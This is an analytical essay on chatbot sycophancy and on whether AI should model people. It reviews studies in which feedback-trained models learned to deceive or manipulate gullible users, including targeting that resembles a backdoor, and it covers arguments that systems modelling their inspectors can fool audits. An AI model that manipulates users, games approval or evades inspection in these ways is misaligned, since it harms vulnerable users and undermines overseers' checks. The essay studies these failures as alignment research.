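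Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they had adopted a false belief. They did so less often than average when they had acted against their own values, probably because they had noticed the problem. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage mistakes that users don't notice, although it would discourage those they recognise.

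### Memory and personalisation

An assistant with memory may already have a record of a user's relationships, worries and past decisions, which it would otherwise have to infer from her messages in each conversation. The background notes in the therapy experiment served as a similar record, and the model learned to use them to decide whom to encourage.

OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Williams and colleagues warn that a model trained on user feedback could learn behaviour that appears only when it has one particular person's stored profile. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. Tests with generic users would be unlikely to find such behaviour.

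People also benefit when a model represents them accurately. In the study by Chen and colleagues, ten of the 19 participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had their attributes right, and one man who was offered dresses would have welcomed advice for men. Participants strongly favoured being able to see and correct the model's representation of them. This would help users correct a wrong guess about their gender, but it wouldn't protect those who are happy to be flattered. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to let people choose among several default personalities. That gives users more control, but they could still choose an agreeable personality.

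### Strategy, reward or imitation

A chatbot might tell people what they want to hear because it works out what will please a particular user. It might also do so because training rewarded agreeable replies, without any plan on its part, or because it learned from text in which people are often agreeable. These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies.

Imitation probably explains some of the behaviour. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model agreed too readily with users' political views before it received any user feedback. They consider it unclear how much of the sycophancy in language models comes from reinforcement learning. But imitation can't explain why the same model began to encourage drug use only after training on approval. The GPT-4o update also suggests that training contributes, although OpenAI changed several things at once.

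The effect of rewarding approval depends on whose approval it is and how developers use it. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to choose the best. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgement. The reward model therefore did not favour such replies, as users seem to in their ratings, but it did not select against them either. It sometimes chose a harmful reply when a harmless one was available.

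The evidence for deliberate strategy is weaker. The targeting in the therapy experiment shows that the model responded to signs of gullibility in users. But each conversation consisted of a single reply, so training could not reward a plan that took several replies to work. The model could have produced the same targeting just by learning to encourage people whose notes contained certain cues. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, though training was unstable.

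Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. Its reasoning about the same user changed depending on whether the notes described her as gullible. It sometimes proposed to manipulate or deceive her, but almost always claimed this was for her own good and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This would be evidence of intent if the written reasoning reflected how the model chose its reply, but earlier research had found that such reasoning does not always do so. Williams and colleagues think the model may have learned to justify whatever training had rewarded. Its frequent appeals to the user's welfare fit that explanation better than they fit a plan to win a thumbs up.

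The methods of Chen and colleagues could help to settle this. Researchers could find the internal direction that represents gullibility in a model trained on approval, alter it and see whether the harmful encouragement starts or stops. A change would show that the model uses its representation of the user, but not that it plans. To test for planning, they could tell the model that gullible users now prefer honest advice and see whether its behaviour changes without further training. If the encouragement is only a habit, it would probably persist, while a model that works out how to win approval should adapt.

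### How well countermeasures work

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety data into the training, but this was not very effective, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model scored no differently from the original on these tests, even without the added safety data.

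The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was worse at detecting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter missed.

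A warning label may not protect users either. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement about as much. Replacing a warm, human-like tone with a neutral one did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so to protect users a developer would have to change what the replies endorse.

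OpenAI restored an earlier model, promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. Its two accounts give no measurements of sycophancy before or after the rollback.

The ratings data from Claude cover a longer period, from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over that year, sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the personal topics where the risk was highest, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether the models had changed, users had become more willing to confide in them, or different people had started leaving ratings. Signs of actual harm also increased in the summer of 2025 but declined towards the end of the year.

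## Would AI be safer if it did not model people?

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urge researchers to develop powerful AI that knows as little about people as possible, alongside systems that learn from human feedback. Their proposal is more drastic than safety data, filters and warning labels, which all leave a chatbot's knowledge of its users in place. They don't regard their arguments as decisive.

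Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge results, such as approving a plan after a limited look at it. Human models describe these procedures, and a system that knows them well can satisfy them without giving people what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that people then lose a way of finding out that this has happened.

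### The independent audit

In their example, developers have built an AI to design a city's transit network and aren't sure that it is safe. They test it on data from invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. How far this should reassure the city depends, they argue, on whether the AI models people. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a design is good, after approval = odds before × P(approved | good) / P(approved | bad)

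Suppose two AI systems each submit a transit design to a city's engineers. One knows about transit but not about people, so its mistakes are unrelated to what the engineers tend to overlook. The other also knows what the engineers check and what impresses them.

| | System that doesn't model people | System that models people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that its design is good, before inspection | 60% | 60% |
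| Chance that engineers approve a good design | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that engineers approve a bad design | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that an approved design is good | 87% | 63% |

Approval multiplies the odds by 4.5 for the first design but by only 1.125 for the second, so the second inspection was of little use. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. As her score rises, it becomes a weaker indicator of what she knows.

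People also don't want to be fooled, and a system that had fully learned this preference wouldn't fool them. But the city would then be assuming that the system had learned it, which is one of the things the inspection should test.

The table assumes that both systems are equally likely to produce a good design, but a system that understands passengers may do better. The city should prefer that system if more than about 86% of its designs are good. At 90%, for example, an approved design would be good 91% of the time. The argument therefore shows that people can check a system without a human model, not that such a system produces better results. Their confidence in a system with a human model has to come from something other than their own checks.

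Leaving out human models doesn't make the audit fully independent. Engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and adjust the system gradually select for versions that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from training, because engineers repeat the cycle far less often than a training process adjusts a network. A check can also lose its independence for simpler reasons. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update, for example, relied partly on the kind of ratings that had shaped the reward.

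### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is that when developers make mistakes in building a system, the very worst outcomes depend on information about people. Suppose developers intend a limited task but accidentally build a system that pursues its objective without limit and with the sign reversed. If the objective describes what people value, the system pursues what they most want to avoid. If it describes puzzle solving, the result may still be a disaster, but nothing in the objective directs the system towards human misery.

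A good psychological model also makes it easier for an AI to do things that nobody intended to reward, such as breaking into a secure computer, hiding an activity or manipulating a supervisor, because it predicts which mistakes people will make. Kumar and Garrabrant think a design that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that uses the model to manipulate them.

People could also exploit a system that has learned human values correctly. If it cares about what people care about, someone can try to control it by threatening those things. This kind of extortion wouldn't work on a system that only proves theorems.

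Two more speculative worries are based on the idea that a detailed enough model of a person might share some of a person's properties. If the model could suffer, running it could be a serious wrong, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". And because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them might develop parts that pursue their own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes the second problem only slightly more likely.

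These arguments suggest that modelling people adds risk, but they do not establish how much. Leaving out human models can also be dangerous. For example, a transit planner without one might run a fast tram line past a school entrance without allowing for children who step out without looking.

### Barring AI from thinking about minds

Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is a strict version of the idea. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one that cannot model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name alludes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner because, according to Arbital, behaviourists of his day avoided discussing what happens inside people's heads. The restriction can also cover other AIs, distant civilisations and the system's own workings, partly to make it harder for the system to improve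 itself. Such an AI could still be extremely good with materials and machines.

Enforcing the restriction would be difficult. The AI would have to recognise whenever it was modelling a person, including when it modelled something people partly affect, such as traffic or the price of steel. Alternatively, human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI studied it. Arbital suggests the AI might open a new subject every second. At that rate, if each check took five minutes, 300 people would have to be checking at any moment.

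In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader doubts that developers would accept such a loss of ability. The reader also argues that an AI which becomes dangerous once it thinks about people must have something deeply wrong with it, which would cause trouble in some other way. This second point is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone, but it is a weaker reply to the audit argument, which is about whether people could discover that something was wrong.

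Garrabrant has since described a version confined to science and engineering. He claims that developers could build a very capable system of this kind without human models, that it might be much easier to make safe, and that its discoveries might be enough to get the world through the dangerous period. He gives the last claim a small but not negligible probability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a narrow scientific system can be very useful without modelling people. Nobody has shown that developers could build a general scientific reasoner the same way, and Garrabrant's examples of what one might achieve, such as better brain scanning, are tentative.

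### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah criticised the proposal in comments on the essay and in a conversation with Garrabrant published in 2021. His most basic objection is that a useful system has to know what people want. He measures this knowledge in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining behaviours. Choosing one transit design from about a million takes 20 bits. If the budget, the terrain and the required travel times supply 12 of them, 256 designs remain, and they may differ in whether passengers feel safe at the stops or can find the exit. A general rule such as "prefer plans with few side effects" supplies only a few more bits. The rest have to come from information about people, and a system with enough of that information has a human model.

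Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this, including that it is hard to specify a complex task without referring to people, and that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. Shah goes further and doubts that anyone would accept the loss of performance. He thinks the research would matter mainly if one developer had a long lead, or if countries coordinated closely enough to hold back the most useful systems.

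Shah also argues that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task and much less on who provides the training feedback. A physics system trained on human feedback may need little knowledge of people, whereas a marketing system needs a lot however it is trained.

Garrabrant answered that feedback on reasoning is different from feedback on results, and Shah accepted the point. People who mark only the final answer to a physics problem reveal little about themselves, but if they also judge how the system reached it, they reveal how people think. Shah suggested, using made-up numbers, that overseeing a system's reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people but a marketing system only 1% more.

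Giving up this oversight is also risky. A system that can't learn from people how to reason has to discover how through a long search, much as evolution did, and may end up with methods that nobody understands. Shah also expects the safety advantage to disappear as a science-only system becomes more capable. If it has goals that more resources would help it achieve, it has a reason to learn about the world, including people. Garrabrant agrees that such a system could only be a temporary measure.

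Shah and Garrabrant both think that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, and that a science-only plan would probably fail. Shah supports steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but he considers a plan based on human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work as the science-only plan. Garrabrant is dissatisfied with every plan and wants researchers to keep both options open.

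Garrabrant and Shah disagree mainly about how well people can oversee a system that models them. Garrabrant thinks that twenty years of work might produce tools that distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He sees no hope of telling whether a very capable system models people to help them or to manipulate them. Banning both kinds of modelling would at least set a rule that someone could check. Shah is more optimistic. He would search for inputs that make the system misbehave, examine the concepts inside its network and test what it would have done in other circumstances.

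Experiments on chatbots give Garrabrant's distinction some support. Chen and colleagues used simple probes to find representations of users, but Williams and colleagues could not establish whether their model planned to manipulate people, even by reading its written reasoning. Both studies used small models, and neither tried all the methods Shah has in mind.

### What remains when systems learn from human text

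Kumar and Garrabrant observed in 2019 that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers of the leading systems chose human text, so their models have absorbed patterns of human behaviour before anyone gives them a task. Keeping human models out would now require different training data or a way to remove what the network has learned.

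Filtering training data by subject could remove psychology textbooks, novels and private messages, but it would be much harder to remove what the remaining text reveals about how people think. A physics paper contains arguments meant to convince a reviewer, and a programmer's comments anticipate what a colleague will misunderstand. Filtering might therefore reduce a system's detailed knowledge of persuasion while leaving it with a basic model of human readers. That could make manipulation harder, but the audit argument depends on the system not knowing what its inspectors overlook, and technical writing contains a lot of evidence about that.

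If engineers remove the knowledge after training, they need a way to check that it is gone. Garrabrant mentions a method for credit scoring, in which engineers train a network so that a second network can't recover an applicant's race from its internal state. They could do something similar for information about users. But success would show only that this second network can't find the information, which might still be encoded in another form. Garrabrant wants a test related to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. He says nobody has yet invented the right version of it.

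Narrow scientific models avoid these difficulties because they never learn from general text, but they also can't take instructions in plain language. If a developer connects one to a language model that chooses its tasks and explains its results, the combined system contains a human model. The audit argument then applies to the language model's output, such as a persuasive summary of a protein's promise as a drug, but much less to the protein's predicted shape, which a laboratory can measure.

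The most practical part of the proposal is checking results independently of human judgement, because this doesn't require building an AI that is ignorant of people. A city can run a trial bus line before it approves a network, and a mathematician can have a program verify a proof. These checks are harder to manipulate than a panel of experts, though a system that trains against them can also learn to exploit their errors. For tasks such as giving personal advice, where success is partly a matter of someone's own judgement, there may be no comparable check.

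### Helping without inferring rewards

A middle course lets the assistant observe people but doesn't ask it to work out what they want. It tries instead to increase their empowerment, meaning their ability to affect what happens. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to maximise

expected value of Σ γ^t I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at step t, s_t is the current state, s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, and γ discounts later steps. I is the mutual information between the person's action and the later state. Suppose a woman chooses between two doors, picking each half the time. If they lead to different rooms, her choice determines where she ends up, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If a box blocks one door, she ends up in the same room either way, and the mutual information is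 0. The assistant gains by moving the box, and it doesn't need to know which room she prefers.

The formula uses the choices she actually makes, so Myers and colleagues call the quantity effective empowerment. If she takes the left door 99% of the time, opening the right one adds only 0.08 bits. This stops the assistant from wasting effort on options she never uses. But a diner who always chooses salad over cake has an effective empowerment of zero, while one who can't decide between them has 1 bit. An assistant able to influence a diner's tastes could therefore raise its score by making her less sure of them.

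Myers and colleagues tested their method in the cooking game Overcooked. A network trained to imitate a human player stood in for the person. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens. AvE, an earlier empowerment method, estimates a person's options from random simulated moves.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
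| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen. But the reward-inference method was only slightly better than random moves in the first kitchen, no better in the second and much worse in the third. Beating it is therefore weak evidence against reward inference in general.

The method also still needs a human model. The assistant learns to predict which states follow each of the person's actions, and those states depend on what she does next. It has to see her actions and learn by trial and error alongside her, or alongside a simulated version of her. A theorem links the objective to her interests:

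average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

It holds when γ is close enough to 1, assuming that she is noisily rational and can eventually reach every state. It also assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so that she is as likely to want to stand in a particular corner of the kitchen as to serve soup. Real goals are not spread evenly, and some reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places. An assistant that maximised the couple's empowerment might try to prevent them from having the child.

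*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. Its training examples come from existing code. A language model estimates how probable each stretch of code is, and the method keeps the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. If every fragment were 95% predictable, a threshold of 80% would allow four fragments and a threshold of 6% would allow 54.

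Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could write at most 20 fragments at a time. 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so some of its appeal may have come from interrupting less. The study didn't include an assistant that tried to infer the programmer's goal.

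The human model here is the language model that estimates what a programmer would write next. The assistant treats a predictable action as one the person doesn't need to decide, which is often right for routine code but wrong for habits. With the 80% threshold that Ellis and colleagues used in simulations, such an assistant would leave the choice to the diner who takes cake on 70% of days, but with the 6% threshold they used in the study with people, it would put the cake on her tray.

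Empowering one person can also take power from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander in small grids with movable boxes. They counted how often the bystander had less influence over events than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
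|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition includes any loss of influence, so these figures don't measure how serious the losses were. Some losses came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there.

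The large difference in the last row probably comes from the human model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that she moved at random, so the assistant using it had less to gain from stopping her. An assumption about someone the assistant wasn't serving may therefore have determined how it treated her.

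Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. This increased her empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered her and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The assistant no longer has to infer what either person wants, but a designer still has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.
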